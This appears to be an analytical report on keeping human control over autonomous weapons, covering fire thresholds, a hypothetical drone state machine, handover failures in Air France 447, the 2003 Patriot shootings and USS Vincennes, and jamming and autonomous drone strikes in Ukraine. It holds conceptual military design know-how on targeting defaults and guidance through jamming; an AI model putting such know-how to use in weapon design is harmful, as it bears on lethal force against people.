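Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system with separate monitors may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary while doing so. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs much more and takes longer to build. For a weapon, somebody has to rank the limits beforehand, since leaving the area might mean flying over a neutral country.

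A monitor adds parts that can fail and gives hackers more to attack, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple, fully tested controller could do the whole job.

### The threshold for acting

The choice between attacking and holding fire again depends on the harm each mistake would do. If *p* is the probability that the target is genuine, L_wrong the loss from attacking a false target and L_miss the loss from failing to attack a genuine one, attacking is at least as good when (1 − *p*) × L_wrong ≤ *p* × L_miss, which means:

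*p* ≥ L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

The table applies this to two invented cases in which *p* is 60%. For the drone, a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed one. For the ship, failing to stop a missile is four times as bad as firing at nothing.

| | Threshold | Expected loss from firing | Expected loss from holding fire | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 20 / 21 = 95% | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | Hold fire |
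| Ship under attack | 1 / 5 = 20% | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | Fire |

A single default for both would be badly wrong for one of them, and it would be predictable. If every weapon held fire whenever its sensors disagreed, an enemy could protect a target just by making the sensors disagree.

After a failed check, the system often has no trustworthy value for *p*. The designer can still choose a default if every plausible value is on the same side of the threshold. Suppose tests show that between 50% and 85% of the drone's targets are genuine when its sensors disagree. The drone should then hold fire, because even 85% is below its threshold. If the ship's figure is between 30% and 90%, the ship should fire, because even 30% is above its threshold. But if the ship's figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the range spans the threshold, so the formula can't determine the default and the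 crew needs another reading or a better sensor.

The ship's low threshold also depends on the assumption that a wrong shot only wastes ammunition. If one false target in ten is an airliner, with a loss of 100 instead of 1, the average loss from a wrong shot is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, and the threshold rises to 10.9 / 14.9, or 73%. If a simple monitor permits automatic fire only at objects flying much lower and faster than any airliner, it prevents most of the worst mistakes, and a low threshold becomes reasonable again.

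Asking an operator is a third choice, but it takes time and can mean lost opportunities. If that loss is 0.1 for the drone and the operator always decides correctly, asking is better than holding fire when *p* is above 10% and better than attacking when *p* is below 99.5%, so the drone should ask in nearly every doubtful case. Real operators make mistakes, especially when they take over suddenly, which narrows this range. For the ship, if the answer would arrive after the missile, asking has the same result as holding fire.

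### A state machine for sensor conflict

Engineers can write such choices as a state machine, a list of the conditions a system can be in and the rules for moving between them. The one below uses invented time limits and is for a hypothetical attack drone that compares its radar with its heat camera once a second.

| State | What the drone does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Follows an approved target and may attack it | Any sensor conflict → Held |
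| Held | Cannot fire, but keeps flying and takes new readings | Ten seconds of agreement → Permitted. No such agreement within 15 seconds → Asking, or Leaving if the link is down |
| Asking | Cannot fire, circles and sends the operator both readings | Operator confirms the target → Confirmed. Operator rejects it, the link fails or 30 seconds pass without an answer → Leaving |
| Confirmed | May attack that target for 60 seconds despite the conflict | Time runs out or a different check fails → Held |
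| Leaving | Disarms and returns to base | Only a reset by the ground crew |

Low fuel or the end of the mission time also sends the drone from any other state to Leaving.

The drone immediately loses permission to fire, asks the operator for approval after 15 seconds and, if the operator never answers, leaves after 45. An approval that arrives at 50 seconds has no effect, because the Leaving state is latched. Each approval should also identify the question it answers, so that a delayed "yes" about one vehicle cannot authorise an attack on another.

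The Held state reduces needless questions to the operator. With a 99% threshold and one check a second, harmless errors trigger a conflict about every 100 seconds. If each conflict went straight to the operator, they would get about 36 questions an hour. The short wait reduces this to about two if the errors are independent. It also leaves the drone needlessly unable to fire about a tenth of the time, which is a small drawback if a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed one.

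This design still depends on navigation. If spoofing caused the conflict, "return to base" may take the drone somewhere else, so the drone needs a way to navigate without the spoofed signal.

A ship's defensive gun could use a similar state machine but fire if nobody responds, whereas the drone does not attack without a response. If the radar tracks an object approaching at missile speed but the heat camera shows nothing, the crew might get five seconds to stop the gun before it fires. Designers should work out the losses again before copying the timeout rule from one weapon to the other.

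### Stopping or continuing in combat

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that in defence it is often better to continue in a degraded state than to stop, because "inaction can itself be a mission failure". It accepts that halting suits many civilian machines when conditions go beyond what engineers have tested. For defence, it calls for systems that can adjust how much risk they accept during a mission.

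The argument is convincing for a ship's missile defence, and for functions such as navigation and communication on almost any platform. It is much weaker for an attack that a drone can try again later. The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction when it exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. Sofia and colleagues want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission on their own when communications fail, so they are not arguing that every attack should continue.

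Controlling a weapon's functions separately avoids some of these dilemmas. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. It describes fail-safe systems that withdraw permission for a hazardous operation without necessarily stopping the whole machine. A drone that has lost permission to fire could keep filming the area, and the footage might help an analyst resolve the sensor conflict.

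The hardest cases are attacks with a defensive purpose. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, failing to destroy it could be five times as harmful as hitting the wrong vehicle, and the threshold for attacking would drop to 1/6, or 17%. But the evidence that it is about to fire may come from the same sensors that just disagreed. A designer should require separate evidence of the threat before lowering the threshold, because otherwise one bad reading could cause the system both to misidentify a vehicle and to attack it with less certainty.

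For the same reason, it matters who adjusts the accepted risk. Auto GCAS lets the pilot choose between a normal setting and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Commanders could similarly choose between tested settings before a mission. Software that lowered its own threshold whenever a mission was going badly would be more dangerous, because poor data can be the cause of the trouble.

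Decision-support software has no weapon to disarm, so its simplest default is to withhold the recommendation. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that blocking output whenever a commercial model is unavailable or not approved for a task may be safer than always allowing it, but is "strategically brittle" without a replacement. They want the state, not the supplier, to control the fallback rules. Their paper is conceptual and tests no system, but the point about replacements is sound. A headquarters that loses its target-recognition software can go back to reading radar images by eye only if it still has enough analysts who know how.

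## How well people perform when control returns to them

An operator who takes over from a machine has to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide what to do and act while there is still time to affect the outcome.

The hypothetical drone in the state machine above waits 30 seconds for an answer. Suppose its operator needs an average of 4 seconds to notice the question, 15 to compare the radar and heat-camera readings, 6 to decide and 2 to respond (all invented figures). The average total is 27 seconds, but if it varies with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, about 35% of answers will arrive too late. A late answer only ends the mission, because the drone returns to base. The ship's gun fires unless the crew stops it within five seconds, so a crew that needed 27 could not stop it. A crew already following the track might manage it, because they would have done most of the noticing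 and understanding before the alarm.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators BEA, sets out what a handover requires. The alert must be strong enough to pull people away from what they are doing, and they must believe it. They must be able to identify the problem quickly and know the first actions by heart. Nothing else in front of them should suggest a different action.

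### Air France 447

BEA drew up that list after the crash of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and their readings diverged. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed soon after by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. This is probably the closest full-scale case of the safeguard, because software detected a sensor conflict and returned control to trained people.

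The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. One took the controls at once and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other said they had lost the airspeed readings. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and left its safe range of flight in less than a minute. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the handover. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, and everyone on board died.

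The copilots noticed within seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they never understood what was happening to the aircraft. BEA's simulation of the first minute suggests that without the pilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left with little change in pitch or altitude, so the pilot's corrections in that minute were more dangerous than the fault.

The cockpit displays made the fault hard to diagnose. The computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds, but the messages showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and quickly replaced one another. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back several times, and just before the stall they indicated that the nose should go up. The displays did not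 show the wing's angle to the air, which would have revealed the stall directly.

The stall warning also stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall, because its software rejected the wing-angle readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A rule meant to discard bad data could therefore have made lowering the nose seem wrong when it was the right action, although the BEA thinks it was probably already too late to recover.

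One crash can't show how often such handovers fail, but BEA also studied 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed on the same family of aircraft. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe range of flight, but there was no sign that any crew had applied the official procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem correctly. In two cases the autopilot came back on while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. Most of these handovers seem to have ended well because a cruising airliner can tolerate some mistakes and the probes recovered within three minutes and 20 seconds. A weapon's operator has a similar margin only if the weapon can safely hold fire in the meantime.

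The copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but never at high altitude. They knew the scenario in advance, so the exercise could not prepare them for being surprised. In summer 2009 Air France added a simulator session that covered high-altitude flight without the normal protections, the approach to a stall and landing without airspeed readings. It also replaced the probes. In 2010 the European regulator told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeeds had been plausible for 30 seconds. This is similar to the waiting period before the hypothetical drone regains permission to fire. BEA recommended that the regulator study a dedicated warning for this kind of sensor conflict and consider requiring a display of the wing's angle.

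### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* attributes the loss to the jet being misidentified as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot missiles later destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The two shootings killed three airmen.

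The first failure was in the equipment that military aircraft carry to show they are friendly, which answers a coded radio query. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that this system "performed very poorly" in the war, as it already had in many exercises. The battery received no friendly reply from the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the aircraft's device had probably lost power but seemed to its crew to be working normally.

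The automation then misclassified the aircraft. A series of tests had already revealed such errors, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory review (Hawley, 2007). Software upgrades did not fully fix the errors, and operators' training did not cover them.

The battery was also isolated. FlightGlobal links its "autonomous mode" to its communications equipment. In air defence, the term means that a battery is operating without direction from a higher headquarters, not that it is operating without a crew. The Defense Science Board found that American air-defence systems could not reliably share and match what their sensors had detected, so a Patriot crew had few ways to check its own system's readings against other sources.

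Finally, the crews were poorly placed to catch the error. Patriot could operate largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", in which training relied on routine drills and inexperienced soldiers held key posts. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules of engagement for self-defence. Hawley concludes that the operators had, in a sense, done what the Army taught them.

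The Defense Science Board accepts that such trust would be needed under heavy missile attack. But the war involved only nine engagements of enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Two wrongful shootings amount to about one in 20,000 flights, which would be a low error rate in most tests, but they were also two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%. Buyers who looked only at the first figure would have badly underestimated the danger to friendly pilots.

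### USS Vincennes

In the Vincennes case, people had most of the right data and still made the wrong decision. Kahn and colleagues, discussed earlier, write that the cruiser's Aegis system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports only part of that account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgment. But the Aegis recordings showed an aircraft inside a civilian air corridor, climbing steadily and sending a civilian code.

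The crew nevertheless labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military code once, early in the flight, and never again. The operator's receiver was set to the area around the airport and did not follow the airliner automatically. The Iranian military also used the airport, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of the possible threat for about four of them. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel over. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

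A crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on as fact without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The large shared screen could not show altitude in real time. The investigators concluded that about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision. That was probably long enough to glance at a console but not to resolve a dispute.

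The investigators never fully explained the false reports. Medical specialists suggested that the crew member, tired, under stress and convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had misperceived data that did not fit this belief. Three others believed the same thing, but it is unclear whether they reached that view independently. As with sensors, agreement among several people adds little evidence if they all heard the same first report over their headsets.

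Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was unidentified, was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered warnings. If Crowe is right, a better altitude display might not have saved the airliner. Both men also reached the broader conclusion that Rogers acted reasonably, which calls for some caution because Crist commanded the forces to which Rogers's ship belonged and Crowe was the country's most senior officer.

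The three cases failed in different places:

| | Air France 447 | Patriot | USS Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Ice probably blocked the airspeed probes | Friend-or-foe equipment worked poorly | Radar data were accurate, but one military code probably came from another aircraft |
| Automation | Handed over control and later gave misleading guidance | Classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Worked as designed |
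| Displays | Did not name the airspeed conflict | Suited heavy missile attacks better than crowded friendly skies | Did not show live altitude on the shared screen |
| People | Pulled the nose up and did not recognise the stall | Trusted a wrong classification | Reported a descent that was not happening and did not check it |

In each case, trained people were present and had some power to prevent the disaster. Only Air France 447 involved a sudden handover from automation. The Patriot crews were supervising a largely automatic system, and the Vincennes crew had been making the decisions all along. These cases also do not show how often people fail, because inquiries rarely examine operators who stop a bad engagement.

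### Reaction times, attention and lost skills

Most controlled research on handovers concerns automated driving. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, an alarm sounds, and researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer. This measures fairly well how quickly people notice and act, but it is a weaker test of whether they understand the situation. A driver can usually see the obstacle through the windscreen, whereas a weapon operator may have only two conflicting sensor readings. A fast response can also be wrong. The Air France pilot took the controls almost immediately but made the wrong inputs.

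Research on alarms probably transfers better to weapon operators. BEA cites studies in which people under a heavy workload failed to respond to sounds, especially alarms that were rare or often false. People also tend to favour what they see over what they hear when the two conflict, and a study of brain activity during a piloting task found signs of the same effect. Weapon operators also divide their attention between crowded screens and alarms, so relying on a sound alone to tell them that a sensor has failed would be unwise.

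Operators may also become less attentive during long periods of uneventful monitoring. Hawley cites research linking overreliance on automation to monitoring failures, and the general who commissioned the Patriot study complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators. This is a plausible risk for anyone supervising a weapon that is nearly always right, but the word "vigilance" can make a design problem sound like a personal failing. Hawley traces the Patriot errors to designers who automated what they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it.

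Skills that automation replaces may also fade. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". BEA describes an internal Air France safety review that found some long-haul pilots were poor at manual flying. Both judgments were made after accidents, and neither rests on measurements of the same people before and after a period without practice. They are good reasons to test operators regularly, but they do not show how often a crew needs to practise to stay competent.

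### Judging early or late

If people perform worst in the last few seconds, it might be better to use their judgment earlier. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is least reliable in combat, where time is short and errors are irreversible.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one that could be carrying explosives or a family. They must judge it by its movements, its timing and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for a decision to kill.

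In this view, the choice between missing a threat and killing civilians is a policy decision. Commanders and designers should make it beforehand, when they have time to think and can be consistent, and the system should then apply it. Operators would stop approving individual targets and watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a change in the pattern of its engagements.

Critics object that combat is too varied for anyone to plan for every case. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data to handle, a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

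That reply is convincing when the soldier and the model have the same information, and Santoro limits the claim similarly. It is weaker when the soldier has information the system lacks. A soldier who sees children climb out of the van needs only a way to stop the attack, not better intuition than the model. The dilemma also leaves out cues that a person would find clear but no engineer thought to include. "A wedding is under way" is a specific observation rather than a vague intuition, but it may not be among a targeting model's inputs.

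The Patriot case supports both sides. As Santoro would expect, the crews' last-minute control did not save the Tornado. But the early decisions were also wrong. Planners had chosen automatic operation to suit heavy missile attacks, and the crews faced many friendly aircraft instead. People on the scene were best placed to notice the mismatch, if their training had encouraged them to look for it. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, and Hawley wanted soldiers, not the software, to make the final decision to fire.

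Watching for patterns works better for some systems than for others. If software recommends 1,000 targets a week, a supervisor could notice an unusual increase in one kind of target. But American Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements during the whole war, and after the Tornado was shot down, anyone looking for a pattern of wrongful shootings had only one case to examine. Tighter rules at that point could not have saved the Tornado's crew, but that one case should have been enough to prompt them.

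Thresholds and default actions are therefore better set in advance, so that nobody has to work them out during an attack. Human judgment during the attack is worth keeping where the operator has separate information and enough time to use it. If the operator has only the machine's information and ten seconds to decide, requiring human approval may mostly determine who gets blamed.

### What could make handovers work better

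Earlier alerts give people more time but cause more false alarms. If the hypothetical drone alerted its operator as soon as its sensors conflicted, the operator would have 45 seconds to respond instead of 30, but would get about 36 false alarms an hour instead of two. BEA found that many crews in earlier incidents had treated brief stall warnings as false, so operators who get frequent alerts could learn to ignore the important one. A reasonable compromise is to mark the conflict on the screen at once and sound an alarm only when the operator needs to respond.

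The alert should also describe the conflict between sensors. "Radar shows a vehicle, heat camera shows nothing, last agreement 20 seconds ago" is more useful than "engagement suspended", which gives only the consequence. BEA made a similar recommendation for airspeed, and Crowe wanted the Aegis screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These proposals follow from the accidents, but the accidents don't prove that a new display would have changed the outcome. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests that describing the conflict may not be enough, so the display should also show what the conflict could mean, for instance that the vehicle may be a decoy.

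Crowe also wanted an officer to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire. This takes little effort and would have suited the Vincennes case well, provided that the officer checked the data rather than just asking the person who had made the report.

Crews need practice with failures they do not expect. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's call for training on complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and BEA asked for surprise in pilots' simulator sessions. The case for this is strong, because both the Patriot crews and the Air France pilots had trained mainly on predictable exercises. It is less clear how much a simulator can surprise a crew, since a crew that enters one for a failure exercise already knows that something will fail. Instructors could hide a sensor fault in an ordinary session and, just as importantly, run many sessions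 with no fault.

Finally, forces can limit how many systems one person supervises. Suppose an operator supervises five of the hypothetical drones, each drone sends two questions an hour, and each answer takes 27 seconds. If the questions arrive independently, the operator will already be busy with another drone about 6% of the time. But if one jammer disturbs all five drones at once, the second answer arrives after 54 seconds and the fifth after 135, and four of the five drones will time out before they get an answer. The limit should therefore depend on how many drones could need help at the same moment rather than on the operator's average workload.

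## How jamming affects fallback to a human

A jammer that disturbs five drones at once may also cut the radio links they need to reach their operator. This is the main weakness of a failsafe that returns control to a person, because jamming can make human control impossible just when it is more needed. Both armies in Ukraine face this problem constantly and have responded by letting onboard software fly the last part of an attack.

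### How a drone loses its operator

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. A link carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report that draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, describes how Russian units jam this link. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones disrupt links over a much wider area. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too, and hills or tall buildings can also block the signal.

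A short-range jammer cuts the link when the pilot is best placed to judge the target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the last 300 metres in 11 seconds, when the pilot would have the closest view. A pilot who is unsure whether a van holds soldiers or a family loses the picture just as it becomes clear enough to tell.

Simple drones have no good default action when they are jammed. CSIS writes in its 2026 paper on defining autonomy that most uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course once they lose their link. Without onboard guidance, a drone carrying a small explosive charge will therefore often come down in an unpredictable place rather than return to base.

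One Ukrainian guidance system, the VGI-9, has a more cautious fallback. It shows the pilot how badly interference is affecting the signal, and the pilot can switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. The drone can then fly through the jammed area without a link, but it does not pick a target, and the pilot can take over again on the other side. This is useful against a jammer on the route, but not against one beside the target.

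### Guidance for the last part of the flight

To attack through jamming, the drone has to follow the target by itself. With the VGI-9, the pilot finds a target in the video, confirms it and activates a lock. The software then flies the drone into the selected point, though the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works. A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and works similarly. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and one algorithm follows the target while another flies the drone. Under the Pentagon's definitions, both systems are semi-autonomous because a person picks the target.

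Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year. According to the website Trench Art, AI targeting spread to short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes fixed-wing drones that fly 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on their targets semi-autonomously.

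Pilots give similar reasons for wanting the technology. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, citing Reuters, describes a pilot in the Kharkiv region who hit "what appeared to be" a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. The pilot said the drone would never have reached it without the extra guidance.

### What the success figures measure

The best-known figures come from CSIS's 2025 report, which estimates that around 10 to 20% of attacks succeed without onboard guidance and 70 to 80% succeed with it. CSIS writes that interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. It gives no count of attacks to support them, and some of the companies it interviewed sell such guidance.

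The report's numbers are also not fully consistent. It calls the improvement three- to fourfold, but going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold increase. Elsewhere it gives a success rate of 10 to 15% for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones and 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots. For those pilots, reaching 70 to 80% would be a 1.4- to 2.7-fold improvement. Much of the reported gain may therefore come from making up for unskilled flying, and less from surviving jamming.

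RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported a lower combat success rate for The Fourth Law's module. All of the first 10 test launches hit their targets, but a pilot in a brigade that bought 100 modules later said that roughly half of its first 20 strikes had succeeded. The crews were still learning, and with so few attempts, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Even 27% is better than 10 to 20%, so the guidance probably helps a lot, though perhaps less than CSIS's figures imply.

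Figures from 2026 are even harder to interpret. RSIS cites analysts' assessment that intermediate-range drones made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. This shows that the drones can hit vehicles far behind the front, but their success rate is unknown without the number launched. The rate would be 65% if Ukraine launched 200 drones and 13% if it launched 1,000.

In all these figures, a hit means that the drone struck whatever the pilot selected, or landed near it. Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily the weakest part. Nobody in these accounts measured how often pilots had identified the object correctly. The Kharkiv pilot's attack counts as a success for the guidance even if the tank was an inflatable decoy.

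In an invented example, pilots select the wrong object in 10% of attacks. At a success rate of 15%, 100 attacks produce 15 hits, including 1.5 on wrong objects. At 75%, they produce 75 hits, including 7.5 on wrong objects. The share of mistakes is the same, but five times as many do damage. The war does not necessarily become more dangerous for civilians if forces launch fewer drones, and CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can achieve what would take eight or nine unguided ones. A lower cost per hit could also encourage more attacks.

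### The test near Bakhmut

In the systems described so far, a person chooses the target before the link fails. In June 2026, New Scientist reported a Ukrainian test without that step. According to *Line Crossed?* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of the story, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The journal's later article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

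Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* attributes the account to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that in the drones' "Terminator Mode" there is "no connection to the drone at all", so nobody can watch through their cameras. His company has not repeated the trial.

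Humans only chose an area and launched the drones into it, and nobody could call off an attack after launch. The area is the only limit Kokhanovskyy describes. Little is known about how the drones recognised targets. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", which would include a medic, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. But a drone maker has an interest in making its product sound formidable, and the software may have been more selective.

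The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. There is no video from the drones, so the report of two deaths must be based on some other observation. The case is best treated as a plausible claim from an interested party.

Ukraine's official position makes confirmation unlikely. Small Wars Journal writes that the country officially fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the guidance modules that Ukrainian forces openly buy. The claim about fielded systems may also be out of date. *NYT* (2026), an article by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

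### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on July 6, 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times investigated it, and Meduza summarises the findings. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from the Molniya attacks on the city found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

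The drone had no antenna, so nobody was steering it at the end, but that does not prove it chose a target, because a missile can fly to stored coordinates without a link or any AI. The argument that it did choose one is based on data from its computer. Ukrainian experts said the data were unencrypted and included terrain images for navigation, along with code that showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

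People had still made an important part of the decision. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station, and the software then looked for propane tanks there. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded close to it.

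It is therefore uncertain how much autonomous targeting contributed to the deaths. The immediate failure seems to have been in steering. A pilot with a good video link might have flown around the building, but might also have hit the tanks and killed more people. Operators created much of the danger when they chose to attack a petrol station in a city. Even software that recognises propane tanks perfectly will not detect a person standing beside one.

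Neither Meduza nor The Insider describes any safeguard on the drone, such as a check for people or a default action if it could not reach the tanks. Without an antenna, it could not have received an order to abort.

Some of the evidence is also less direct than the headlines suggest. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other wrecked drones with Nvidia modules, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Meduza says the unencrypted data came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider refers to computers from other Russian drones. All the technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, although Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin module. The company denies selling the modules in Russia and says it cannot track resales.

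Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Whether the drone was a "fully autonomous" weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it, but if it was the petrol station, a person did, and the drone was closer to a guided missile steering to a particular point of impact. The Pentagon's phrase "specific target group" has the same ambiguity. The Bakhmut test is easier to classify because, on Kokhanovskyy's account, nobody had selected anything more specific than an area.

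### Other ways to keep human control

Forces can protect the link, use the operator's judgment before it fails, or stop the attack when it fails.

| Method | What the operator controls | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The whole attack, with live video | Range ends with the cable, which is expensive |
| Jam-resistant radio | The whole attack, while the link holds | Higher price, delayed video and possible failure against a stronger jammer |
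| Approval before the link fails | Which object the drone attacks | The operator judges from further away, and civilians may arrive afterwards |
| Limits on area, time and target type | The conditions for an attack | Software chooses each target, so civilians inside the area depend on its accuracy |
| Abort on lost link | Whether an attack may go on, as long as the link works | An enemy can stop attacks by jamming, and the drone still has to come down somewhere |

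A fibre-optic drone unwinds a cable as thin as fishing line, which carries commands and high-resolution video (Forces News, 2026). Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, so this method best preserves the operator's ability to call off an attack at the last second. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and Kyiv Independent describes the country as far less reliant on cable than Russia.

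According to the Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. One spool therefore costs about as much as seven radio drones, which at a success rate of 15% would score about one hit between them, though probably not at a range of 50 kilometres. A cable can also snag or break, and its weight means the drone can carry less explosive or battery weight.

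Jam-resistant radios typically change frequency when they detect interference. CSIS reports that the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, kept working on a test range with seven powerful jammers, then flew about 95 kilometres past the front line and found a Russian air-defence battery. But the V-BAT is reusable, and forces can't put equally capable equipment on every small drone that they expect to lose. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* adds that digital video resists interference better but costs more and has a longer delay. For front-line FPV drones, a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can decide whether an attack succeeds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about half a metre in 20 milliseconds and nearly three metres in 100.

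With most Ukrainian onboard guidance, a human approves the target before the link fails. The weakness of this method is that the target is approved from far away. CSIS gives an average range of 1 kilometre in combat for target recognition and lock-on, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Locking on early keeps the drone clear of short-range jammers, but unless the camera can zoom in, a vehicle 1 kilometre away looks only a tenth as wide in the image as it does at 100 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone then takes 36 seconds to reach the target. In that time, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could cover 500 metres and stop next to the target.

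Limits on area, time and target type do not need a communications link. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, is working towards drones that find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. Its software can recognise infantry, tanks and artillery as well as civilian cars and minivans, so a commander could in principle tell it to ignore the civilian vehicles. How well this protects civilians depends mostly on where they are. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones (the figures are invented).

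| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
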